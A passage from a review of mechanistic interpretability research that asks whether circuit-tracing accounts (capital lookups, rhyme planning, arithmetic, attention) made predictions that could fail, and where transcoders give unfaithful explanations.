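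A more direct remedy is to train transcoders to respond to small input changes as the model does, as well as to reconstruct accurately and sparsely. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposal for this called *Jacobian matching*. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. Training would penalise differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the original's.

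Jacobian matching should catch the shortcut in the hand-built network. At the input above, a small increase in e raises i by the same amount in the real second layer. In the transcoder, no second-layer feature is active, so i does not respond to e, and the penalty would include this difference. But derivatives describe only small changes, and steering experiments make large ones. Also, once researchers train a transcoder to match small disturbances, agreement on such disturbances is no longer an independent check, so they would need to test it on kinds and sizes of disturbance that the training did not include.

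Simpler changes to training may not be enough. Another commenter on the transcoder post penalised what a feature writes to each layer separately, so that one feature writing to several layers was no longer penalised less than several features writing to one layer each. In transcoders for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) trains directly on an intervention score to predict a circuit in one model from a circuit in another. For each component, it blends the activation from the normal prompt with the activation from an altered prompt, in proportion to how much the predicted circuit relies on that component. Because the blend is smooth, training can adjust the prediction to improve the score. This shows that researchers can optimise for behaviour under intervention,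 but if the score sometimes ranks a worse circuit above a better one, those errors would carry over into training.

Another option is to do without a replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons and report that these are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Intervening on a neuron changes part of the original model, so researchers don't need to ask whether a transcoder learned the right mechanism. They still have to choose the steering factor, layer and pass criterion.

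Researchers can also design the test so that a wrong account has a good chance of failing. In May 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described two features that both seemed to be about the colour green. The first connected mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, while the second had more general connections, including one to a "say green" feature. From these connections, the researchers reasoned that only the second could change the model's answer to "What is the color of grass?", and that the first should matter for a question about the hex value of green. Reversing the first feature did change the answer to the hex question, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

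They then assembled 10 groups of three to five features that look alike locally, where only one feature in each group has a steering effect on a given prompt. The baseline for the predictions is random guessing, which would find the right feature in about two or three of the ten groups. The comparison is strictest if the analyst records the choice in each group before anyone steers the features, and uses the same steering factor and the same rule for the layers throughout.

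## Which circuit accounts made predictions that could have failed?

Four questions help to show how much risk a published prediction carried:

- Did the researchers state the prediction before they ran the test?
- Was it specific, so that a near miss would have counted against the account?
- Would a rival account have predicted something else?
- Did it hold on inputs other than the one that suggested the account?

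Papers rarely establish whether a prediction came before the result, because researchers write them after the results are in. Readers can usually judge the other requirements for a falsifiable prediction from the experiment itself.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, gives the two best-known circuit accounts, both of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published examples as success cases. A published account may have passed a hard test, but readers can't tell how many others the researchers dropped.

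### The capital of the state containing Dallas

On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group labeled "say a capital". Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contains a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning runs alongside a shortcut.

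The natural alternative explanation is that the model gets its answer entirely from the shortcut. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post about the research, describes such a model, which has seen the question in training and repeats the answer without connecting Dallas to Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed each group of features by a factor of −2. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). This fits the two-step account but hardly tests it, because the prompt still calls for the capital of a state. A model that had lost the information about the city would probably name a state capital under either account.

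In the better test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, which the model then completed with "Sacramento", and collected the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. They repeated this with features from four other prompts.

| City in the other prompt | Features swapped in | Strength | Model's answer to the Dallas prompt |
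|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | +2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | +2 | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | +8 | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | +8 | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | +8 | Constantinople (93%) |

The two-step account predicts one particular city for each swap. If the model relied only on the shortcut, swapping the Texas features would not have changed its answer from "Austin", because "Dallas" was still in the prompt and its features were still active. The answer did change, which is strong evidence against a pure shortcut.

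A subtler explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the California features promote "Sacramento" directly, without combining with anything about capitals. The researchers found those features in a graph that explains why the model says "Sacramento", so they might do this, and the swap would then succeed even if the model never took a second step. One suppression result counts against this explanation. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" on the original prompt, the model stopped naming capitals although the Texas features stayed active, so the Texas features do not produce "Austin" on their own. A cleaner test would put the California features into a prompt about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The model should answer "Los Angeles" if the two-step account is right and "Sacramento" if the features promote it directly.

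The intervention strengths make this evidence weaker. Places outside the United States needed an intervention four times as strong, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit for states. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the difference, and raising the strength until the answer changes gives the account extra chances to succeed. Still, a stronger intervention would not by itself produce the right city. When Birardi and Paulo tried similar swaps between states on a different model, their labeled features redirected the answer far more often than random ones, though not for every pair. The prediction has therefore also held up on new inputs, though less reliably.

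Lindsey and colleagues say they chose feature labels and groupings before measuring the results of interventions, which rules out regrouping the features to suit a result. Their statement does not cover the intervention strengths, the layers or the list of places, and the paper contains no dated record of what they expected each swap to do.

### Planning a rhyme

A model writing the second line of a couplet could improvise, ignoring the rhyme until the last word and then choosing a rhyming word that fits. Or it could plan, choosing a rhyming word first and then writing a line that leads up to it.

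Anthropic says the team set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected a graph with two parallel paths, one ensuring that the last word made sense and the other that it rhymed. Given the prompt "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for words that rhyme with "it" instead activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, the token that ends the first line. Those features then pushed the model towards "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

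The graph contradicted what the researchers believed when they computed it. This is some evidence against the worry that analysts find only what they expect, since people who expect improvisation, and group features to fit that expectation, are unlikely to end up with a plan at the line break. However, the researchers reported their expectation only afterwards, with no dated record of it. Refuting one account also does not confirm its replacement, which the researchers wrote to fit the graph.

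The new account made predictions, which the researchers tested by changing features at the newline. They first kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and looked only at how the model finished the line.

| Change at the newline | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% |
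| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% |
| Suppress "rhymes with it" and inject "rhymes with ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

They then let the model write the whole second line and drew 500 samples for each experiment. With "green" injected, 73% of the lines ended in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". An improvising model might have mentioned the colour earlier and still ended on a rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". An improvising model would not be expected to adjust earlier words to fit the last one.

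The researchers also moved the intervention along the prompt, one token at a time, and found that it changed the ending only at the newline. The two accounts make different predictions here. If the model chose the word at the last moment, the intervention should have worked best near the end of the line.

Lindsey and colleagues tried other inputs by injecting "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The random sample is a strength, but the scoring is less clear. Their examples of success include a "rabbit" injection that produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare." Either that row was included for its "green" line, or the scoring accepted a near synonym.

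The 25 poems show that the model will write towards a word that someone has planted, but not whether it makes plans of its own in those poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder missed the features or that the model does not always plan. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they mean that a poem in which no plan is found cannot count against the account.

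### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, the first author of *Circuit Tracing*, set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later (*forward planning*) and to write a context in which the word fits (*backward planning*).

Their simplest task requires planning one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest chose "an" reliably. After studying some of the graphs by hand, they wrote a rule for finding planning features automatically. A feature counts if it is active on the last word of the prompt and either promotes the planned word (or the start of it)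 or that word appears in at least five of the ten example texts that activate the feature most strongly.

With the rule fixed, they could test the account across a whole dataset. Switching off the planning features made the models do worse on the "an" examples they had got right. Multiplying the features by five greatly improved results on the "an" examples they had got wrong, including in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. Neither change had much effect on the "a" examples, where the model can succeed by always guessing the more common word. Multiplying random features did not help.

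Hanna and Ameisen also tested a rival explanation, that the "accountant" feature promotes the word "an" directly. If so, its effect should persist when every other feature is frozen. When they froze the others, the effect became much weaker, which means much of it passes through intermediate features such as "say an". This comes close to testing a graph-based prediction on new prompts, although the results include the examples whose graphs they had already inspected.

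The results were weaker for rhyme. A larger Qwen model wrote 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and each tested model completed the couplets. The larger tested models rhymed more than half the time and often had features for a rhyme ahead of time, but even they showed no backward planning. A model can evidently represent the sound it needs without building the line around a particular word.

Other work on open models is more favourable. *What's the Plan?* (2026) introduces measures of forward and backward planning and reports evidence of both in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from a model's activations. The probes did well at the last word of the first line, as expected. They also did well at the newline, and this result was stronger in larger models. But a probe can read information that the model never uses. The newline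 comes straight after the rhyming word, so information about that word could reach it without any plan for the next line.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) is the most demanding test so far of whether the newline result carries over to open models. It uses four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six publicly available cross-layer transcoders. No tool could compute attribution graphs for these transcoders on Jacopin's consumer graphics card, so Jacopin looked instead for features that promote rhyming words. These features may differ from the planned-word features in Claude.

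In one set of runs, the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, and steering worked only at the last token. Of 444 combinations of prompt and rhyme, 247 had a detectable effect, and in all 247 the effect was largest at that token. Random features also had their largest effects there, though these were much smaller. A peak at the end of the prompt may therefore show only where any intervention has the most effect. This makes the result in Claude more interesting, because its peak was several words earlier, which this explanation would not predict.

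In another set of runs, the prompt stopped at the newline and the model had to write the whole line, as Claude did. Jacopin registered the pass criteria before the runs, which produced 8,640 lines. Steering at the newline strongly affected the first word of the line instead of the rhyme. With one Gemma transcoder, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not follow it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out," which opens with the injected "around" but still ends on the poem's own rhyme. An improvising model would behave like this, so the test that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude could evidently have failed.

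Jacopin's counts illustrate why it helps to fix a measure beforehand. Under the registered measure, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 of 720 with that transcoder. Jacopin judged this measure too generous because it counts a line that ends on the injected word as a success, and recounted the lines in several stricter ways, labeling the recount exploratory. Without lines ending on the injected word, the number rose from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance. Under the strictest rule, which skips every line containing the injected word, the number fell from about 20 at baseline to zero, and Jacopin concludes that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced without it. That conclusion doesn't follow, because 703 steered lines opened with the injected word. At most 17 lines were left to count, and at the baseline rate they would yield about half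 a rhyme.

A final experiment used no transcoders or features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the word that ended the third line, copied the model's entire internal state at the newline from one poem into the other, and let the model write the fourth line. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The design could have detected a rate of 1.4%. This removes the objection that the transcoders had missed the plan, at least for Gemma 2 2B. Llama rhymed too rarely in this format for the test to work.

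Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" in these models and declines to call the original claim refuted. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the models improvise, and reviewers objected that a failure to find a plan could not establish that. The caution is right, because Jacopin estimates that the models are hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and planning may appear only in larger models. But that explanation could excuse any failure in a small model. To turn it into a prediction that could fail, someone would have to name the model size at which the newline test should start to succeed.

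Small choices also affected the results. On one Qwen model, injecting a feature matched to the target word, instead of the strongest feature for its rhyme group, raised the measured effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. Even then, the word's probability was only 0.9%, too low to change much of what the model writes. A researcher could report either ratio from the same model and transcoder.

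Researchers also cannot easily run the test outside poetry. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search of two transcoders for other domains in which to look for a planning position. Rhyme groups had their own clusters of features, but types of code and cooking terms did not. Models may also plan in those domains, but this method could not show it.

### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

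The capital and rhyme accounts each explain a particular behaviour. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried something different and predicted from the graph whether a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in five stages:

1. Let the model solve problems step by step, and mark each step as correct or incorrect. A program marked logic and arithmetic problems. A larger language model marked GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the researchers reviewed many of its labels.
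2. Replace the model's MLPs with per-layer transcoders and compute an attribution graph for each step.
3. Prune each graph to about 80% of total influence.
4. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features remain, how their influence is spread across layers, how densely they connect, and how confident the model is in its output.
5. Train a classifier on these numbers to tell wrong steps from correct ones.

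No one labels features or builds a narrative from them at any stage, so an analyst has less to adjust after seeing the answer. The claim that graphs of wrong steps differ in shape from graphs of correct ones is also more modest than a circuit account, and a poor score would contradict it.

The main score is the AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with ten others, which used the model's output probabilities or raw activations. They also trained the classifier on one task and tested it on another.

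| Tested on | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three tasks | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 45.8 and 61.6 | 65.2 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 55.1 and 69.6 | 90.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.4 and 57.0 | 70.6 | 62.6 |

On its own task, the classifier beat every rival method each time, but it is less useful in practice than its scores suggest. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks. In the logic problems, where only 0.2% of steps are wrong, it would find 190 of the 200 wrong steps in every 100,000 and raise about 79,000 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and say it needs too much computation for everyday checking.

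Classifiers trained on one task mostly failed to transfer to another, beating the best rival method in only one of six cases and doing worse than guessing in two. Zhao and colleagues list as a finding that errors leave a different trace in each domain. They had hypothesized that wrong steps have a distinct structural fingerprint, but did not specify whether it would be the same everywhere. Successful transfer would have supported a general fingerprint, and they took failed transfer as evidence of domain-specific ones, so only the test within each task could have counted against the hypothesis.

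Most of the signal seems to remain without the summary numbers that describe how the graph's nodes connect, since removing them lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9. The summary numbers also include the probability and entropy of the model's output, which some rival methods use. Removing the group that contains these two lowered the score to 89.6, so they explain little of the classifier's advantage. The classifier could also have been detecting the difficulty of the problem instead of a faulty computation, but it kept its lead on arithmetic problems with five, seven and ten operators.

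Zhao and colleagues then examined individual errors. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added 7. The graph showed a strongly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

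The researchers corrected a step where the model multiplied too early by suppressing a last-layer feature that promotes multiplication. They call this evidence that the signatures cause the errors, but it supports only a weaker claim. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the next word, so suppressing this one makes the model less likely to write "Multiply", whatever led it to multiply too early, and addition was the obvious alternative. For a better test, the researchers could switch off the same feature in every step with an order-of-operations error, and in steps where multiplying is correct, then count the errors this corrects and the new ones it causes.

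The paper does not show when Zhao and colleagues wrote down the hypothesis or the predictions for the interventions. This matters less for the classifier, because a score on test problems limits how far anyone can fit the answer afterwards, though researchers can still choose the graph statistics, the pruning threshold or the type of classifier by looking at test scores. No similar limit applies to the two repaired errors.

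| Case | Stated before the test? | Specific? | Did a rival predict otherwise? | Did it hold on new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital swap (Lindsey and colleagues) | Labels and groups, by the researchers' account; no dated predictions | Yes, one city for each swap | Yes, if the rival is a pure shortcut | Yes for five places; less reliably for state pairs in another model |
| Rhyme planning in Claude (Lindsey and colleagues) | Opposite belief, reported afterwards; no dated predictions | Yes, the last word of the line | Yes | In 70% of cases, over 25 random poems |
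| "A" or "an" in Qwen-3 (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*) | Not shown | Yes, the next word | Yes, and the researchers tested it | Yes, across a dataset with a fixed rule |
| Rhyme planning in small models (Jacopin) | Yes for the criteria; the recount came later | Yes, the rhyme of the line | Yes | No sign of a plan at the newline |
| Wrong steps from graph shape (Zhao and colleagues) | Not shown | Yes, correct or incorrect for each step | Partly, through comparison with other methods | Yes within a task; mostly no between tasks |
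| Repairing a wrong step (Zhao and colleagues) | Not shown | Yes, the next step | Hardly | Not shown; single cases only |

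## Which circuit accounts were later contradicted?

Jacopin did not find a rhyme plan in small open models, but this does not contradict the account of Claude's planning, which concerns a different model. In other cases, researchers found errors in a graph, or in an interpretation of one, by studying the same model that the graph was meant to explain. The error can be a connection that the model lacks, a misleading label, a missing step, or a mechanism that the model does not use. An account with one bad label may still predict behaviour well, but an account of the wrong mechanism will fail wherever that mechanism and the real one give different answers.

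### A rule that fitted one of two results

For the sum 36 + 59, the attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature that promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum at about 92. Together, the paths give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for either number's final digit suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. Reversing the features for either number's rough size suppressed the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. Both results agree with the graph, though they could have contradicted it if the two paths had been entangled.

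The trouble came with the exact answers. With the 6 reversed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had doubled the 9, but with the 9 reversed it answered 91, not the 92 that doubling the 6 would give. Ameisen and colleagues call such interpretations "numerology".

From the first result alone, readers could reasonably have believed that a model missing one digit doubles the other. But a confident wrong answer that fits a neat rule is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the intervention scrambled the last digit, with all nine wrong digits equally likely. The doubling rule would fit any one result by chance one time in nine, and at least one of two results about 21% of the time. An analyst who picks the rule after seeing the answer has more chances to find a match. With the 6 reversed, an answer of 99 would suggest that the model kept the surviving 9, and 93 would suggest that it subtracted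 6 from 9. Including 98, which fits doubling, three of the nine wrong digits have a ready explanation.

Both experiments were consistent with the main account, so the error was in a detail added to it. An analyst who still believed in doubling could reverse the 6 and check whether a lookup feature for two final nines switches on, as it should if the model adds 9 and 9. The analyst could also repeat the intervention on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and count how often the doubled digit appears.

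### Tracing a mechanism that researchers already knew

In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien partly explained how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 11. They found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. The task is a good test for circuit tracing because much of the computation happens in the MLPs and the results can be compared with the 2023 findings.

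The interpretability company Goodfire made the comparison in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, of which about 79 are active on an average token. They drew the graph for the 1711 prompt and took the 16 features with the largest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. To see what each feature does, they ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much the feature promoted each possible end year.

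The graph recovered the overall route, in which features on the "11" feed features at the end of the prompt, mostly in later layers. Several of the most influential ones promote large numbers. The texts that activate these features most strongly also fit the task. For example, one feature in layer 8 fires where a later date is about to appear, even when the date is in Roman numerals.

The label "greater-than feature" fits less well once the starting year changes. The layer 8 feature promotes end years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 after 1790. On the prompt the researchers used to select features, a constant preference for large numbers looks the same as a comparison with 11, so only the other prompts could distinguish them.

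The formula behind these measurements explains part of the puzzle. A feature's contribution to an end year is

contribution = a(start year) × c(end year)

where a is the feature's activation and c depends only on the direction it writes. The starting year can therefore make the feature stronger or weaker, but it cannot change which end years the feature prefers. No single feature can compare two years through its direct effect on the output. A comparison would have to come from many features that are active for different starting years and promote different end years. Goodfire found some that suit this role, including one that contributes only when the starting year is 11. The researchers thought that such features looked more like special-case lookups than the 2023 neurons did. They may still be the parts from which the comparison is built. Adding up all the features' contributions for each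 starting year would show whether the total favours later years, but Goodfire presents the features one at a time.

Other features had no clear counterpart in the 2023 work. One promotes even end years when the starting year is odd. It also fires before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general. Another, the 14th most influential of 137 for its output, promotes small numbers after small starting years, which Goodfire describes as seemingly incorrect for the task. But a war that began in 1711 probably ended before 1730, so favouring nearby years can help a model predict text, and the feature looks like a mistake only if the model's task is defined by the name researchers gave it.

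The evidence does not fully support the researchers' claim that their results validate the method's ability to find structure with little human guidance. They hand-picked the features they present for being clear or interesting, and they report no interventions, so they did not test whether the parity feature affects GPT-2's answers. They also suggest that averaging over several prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. The comparison did expose misleading labels with little effort, by running the same features on other inputs.

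### Shortcuts that come from the transcoder

A graph can also be wrong because the transcoder computes its answer by a shorter route than the model does. For the Copenhagen analogy described earlier, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Ameisen and colleagues count the shorter path mainly as a benefit, because an analyst can't follow a long chain if the transcoder has missed a single link. But the shorter graph leaves out a loop that the original model may contain, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

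An analyst could settle this by suppressing the Denmark features in a middle layer of the original model and checking whether the later Copenhagen features weaken. They should weaken if there is a loop, but not if a single early feature writes to every layer.

The hand-built network described earlier showed that the training penalty can favour such shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also gives a case from a real language model, where the two kinds of transcoder lead to opposite accounts. Gemma-2-2B can recite the MIT License, a short software licence found in many code files. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model continues with "sell".

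| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| What feeds "sell" | features for forms of the word "sell", and features for lists of present-tense verbs | features for forms of "sell", fed mostly by features in the first two layers |
| What those features respond to | grammar, the "and/or" construction and the software context | particular words, or almost any text |
| Resulting account | general grammar, with a small memorised correction | memorised text |

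The researchers used a language model to write 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The verb features fired where expected on 11 of the 20 verb-list prompts and on none of the controls, so they are not specific to the licence. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and pushed it towards forms such as "publishing" on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph.

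This counts against the pure memorisation account, though not decisively. One of the steered features is in the model's last layer, where a change affects the next word almost directly, regardless of the earlier computation. The researchers concede that the model might retrieve the licence by a shallow lookup, and that the intermediate steps might be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders. One reader replied that the case shows only that the cross-layer transcoder missed a feature on this prompt. The researchers answered that their theory predicts exactly this failure, with features missing from the middle layers.

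Per-layer transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the original model doesn't have. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, uses a model that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two neurons per number are enough, one for positive values and one for negative values, and a transcoder trained on random lists learns this solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognises this list and writes out the whole answer at once, although the model has no such mechanism.

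Suppose the false feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it writes that value to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list, where all three inputs are 1, its activation is 1 and the answer is right. The transcoder's sparsity penalty is also lower because it uses one feature where the true mechanism uses three. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the model changes only the first output, to 1.1, but the false feature raises all three. Testing only the repeated list would not reveal this difference.

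Olah found that these false features depend on the combination of how often the data point is repeated and how strongly training rewards sparsity. The Jacobian matching described earlier, which trains the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the model does, removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three affected numbers stayed slightly off. He does not expect a perfect match to be the right goal in language models, because superposition would blur the model's own derivatives. He also asks readers to treat the note as very preliminary.

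This matters most for texts like the licence, which appears many times in web data. Training rewards a transcoder for memorising such a text whether or not the model did. A graph that shows memorisation could therefore come from the transcoder's training, and the analyst needs evidence from the original model before believing it. The graph might also be right, since models do memorise some texts, as Olah notes.

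### The step that frozen attention hid

Ameisen and colleagues give a multiple-choice example that asks when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, a feature for tokens following "(b)" promotes the answer "B". Every edge may be correct, but the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affects the answer by changing where attention heads attend. They found features that seemed to mark the correct option and guessed at the rest, labeling the guess as conjecture.

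Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method four months later to explain attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and a higher score lets it copy more from that token. The score depends on the current token, called the query, and the earlier token, called the key. Because the calculation is linear in each of them, the researchers can split the score into a sum over pairs of features:

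score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × aⱼ × mᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of a feature at the query and a feature at the key, and mᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights and the two features' directions. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend where it did. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge to find which heads to examine.

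For the multiple-choice question, the important heads tend to attend to whatever the "correct answer" features mark, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's response, which supports the earlier guess. The origin of the features is still only partly known. They seem to combine the year 1945 with the question about the war, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

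The account also cannot apply to prompts that list the options before the question. A model processes tokens from left to right, so it can mark an option as correct only if the question came first. Otherwise it must find the answer some other way, and an analyst would need to test that format before generalising from this graph to all multiple-choice questions.

The graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt had a similar gap, which the standard explanation of copying heads filled. Attention tracing showed that the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads, which connect first names to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the scores of a set of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic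 aunt names. On a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", they also found a literal match between "Mary" and the token that had followed "Mary". The standard explanation was therefore incomplete for these prompts, which the original graph could not have revealed.

In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow and "No" if the colour is red. The researchers expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but attention tracing showed no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour is right, and others when it is wrong. The same heads seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again without clear signs that the model first calculated the sum.

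Kamath and colleagues suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature, but only in what the relevant heads read at the query. Attention shifted from the heads that detect a match to the heads that detect a mismatch, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This shows that the heads can decide the answer. The evidence against the expected account is weaker, since a feature that the dictionary missed would also leave no clear trace. If the newer account is right, the expected one had the mechanism entirely wrong, and an analyst who labeled the features with it in mind might still have made them fit.

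The extension by Kamath and colleagues introduces its own analysis choices. It uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, which makes each head's contribution easy to calculate but makes the edges through MLPs nonlinear. Those edges may hold only very near the prompt under study. The method also explains a head's score for one token at a time, although attention depends on how that score compares with the scores for all the other tokens.

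Besides attention, graphs omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity matters. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that features for familiar people switch off "can't answer" features. The paper identified them by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and examining the features active on at least one prompt of each pair. A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would suggest that the model only recalls a fact, without showing that it also had to suppress a refusal.

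In other cases the transcoder misses almost everything. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. These nodes made the failure visible, so nobody could have built a confident account from the graph.

### Ten features or one curve?

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The attribution graph suggests that the model tracks its position in the current line and the width of earlier lines, uses these to estimate how many characters remain, and compares that estimate with the length of the word it plans to write next.

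The model's average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 form a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. The ten position features look like separate detectors, with one firing when the line is 35 to 55 characters long and another at 45 to 65, but they mark points along this curve. The model can represent any position between them by mixing the two or three nearest features.

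Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, so the curve did not refute the graph. It corrects a stronger claim an analyst might have drawn from the graph, that the model has ten distinct counters. They call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" that the dictionary imposes on the explanation. The curve also clarified how certain attention heads detect that the end of a line is near. They rotate the curve for position so that it lines up with the curve for line width at a fixed offset.

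They tested the account in the original model. On a prompt whose line was 42 characters long, they replaced the part of the activations that encodes position with its average at other character counts, and this changed where the model broke the line. Removing the six-dimensional space made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise.

A linear probe, which assumes that the count lies along a straight line, predicted it with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Anyone who ran only this simpler test could have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count as a single number growing in one direction.

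### When the test is at fault

A circuit account can fail a test and still be correct. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* includes experiments on ten small models whose computation the researchers knew. The circuits for those computations gave the same answers as the intact models on 97% to 100% of new prompts. The researchers then made altered circuits of the same size by swapping some of the right connections for wrong ones, and checked which circuit scored better on the usual intervention measure.

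On one of the ten tasks, when zeros replaced the signals outside the circuit, the score misranked 71.7% of the pairs that included the known circuit. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they were paired with. Using signals from other prompts instead of zeros cut the error rate to 1.1%.

The greater-than task that Goodfire traced shows the same sensitivity. The researchers altered the 2023 circuit in many ways and compared the altered versions in pairs. The score ranked the worse version higher in 4.4% of pairs when the intervention used signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when it used zeros, which is no better than chance. These experiments tested circuits of heads and edges, so the percentages do not carry over to attribution graphs. But an analyst may reject a correct account after one failed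 intervention, or keep a wrong one by trying interventions until it passes.

### How often do circuit accounts fail?

The known failures came to light in different ways.

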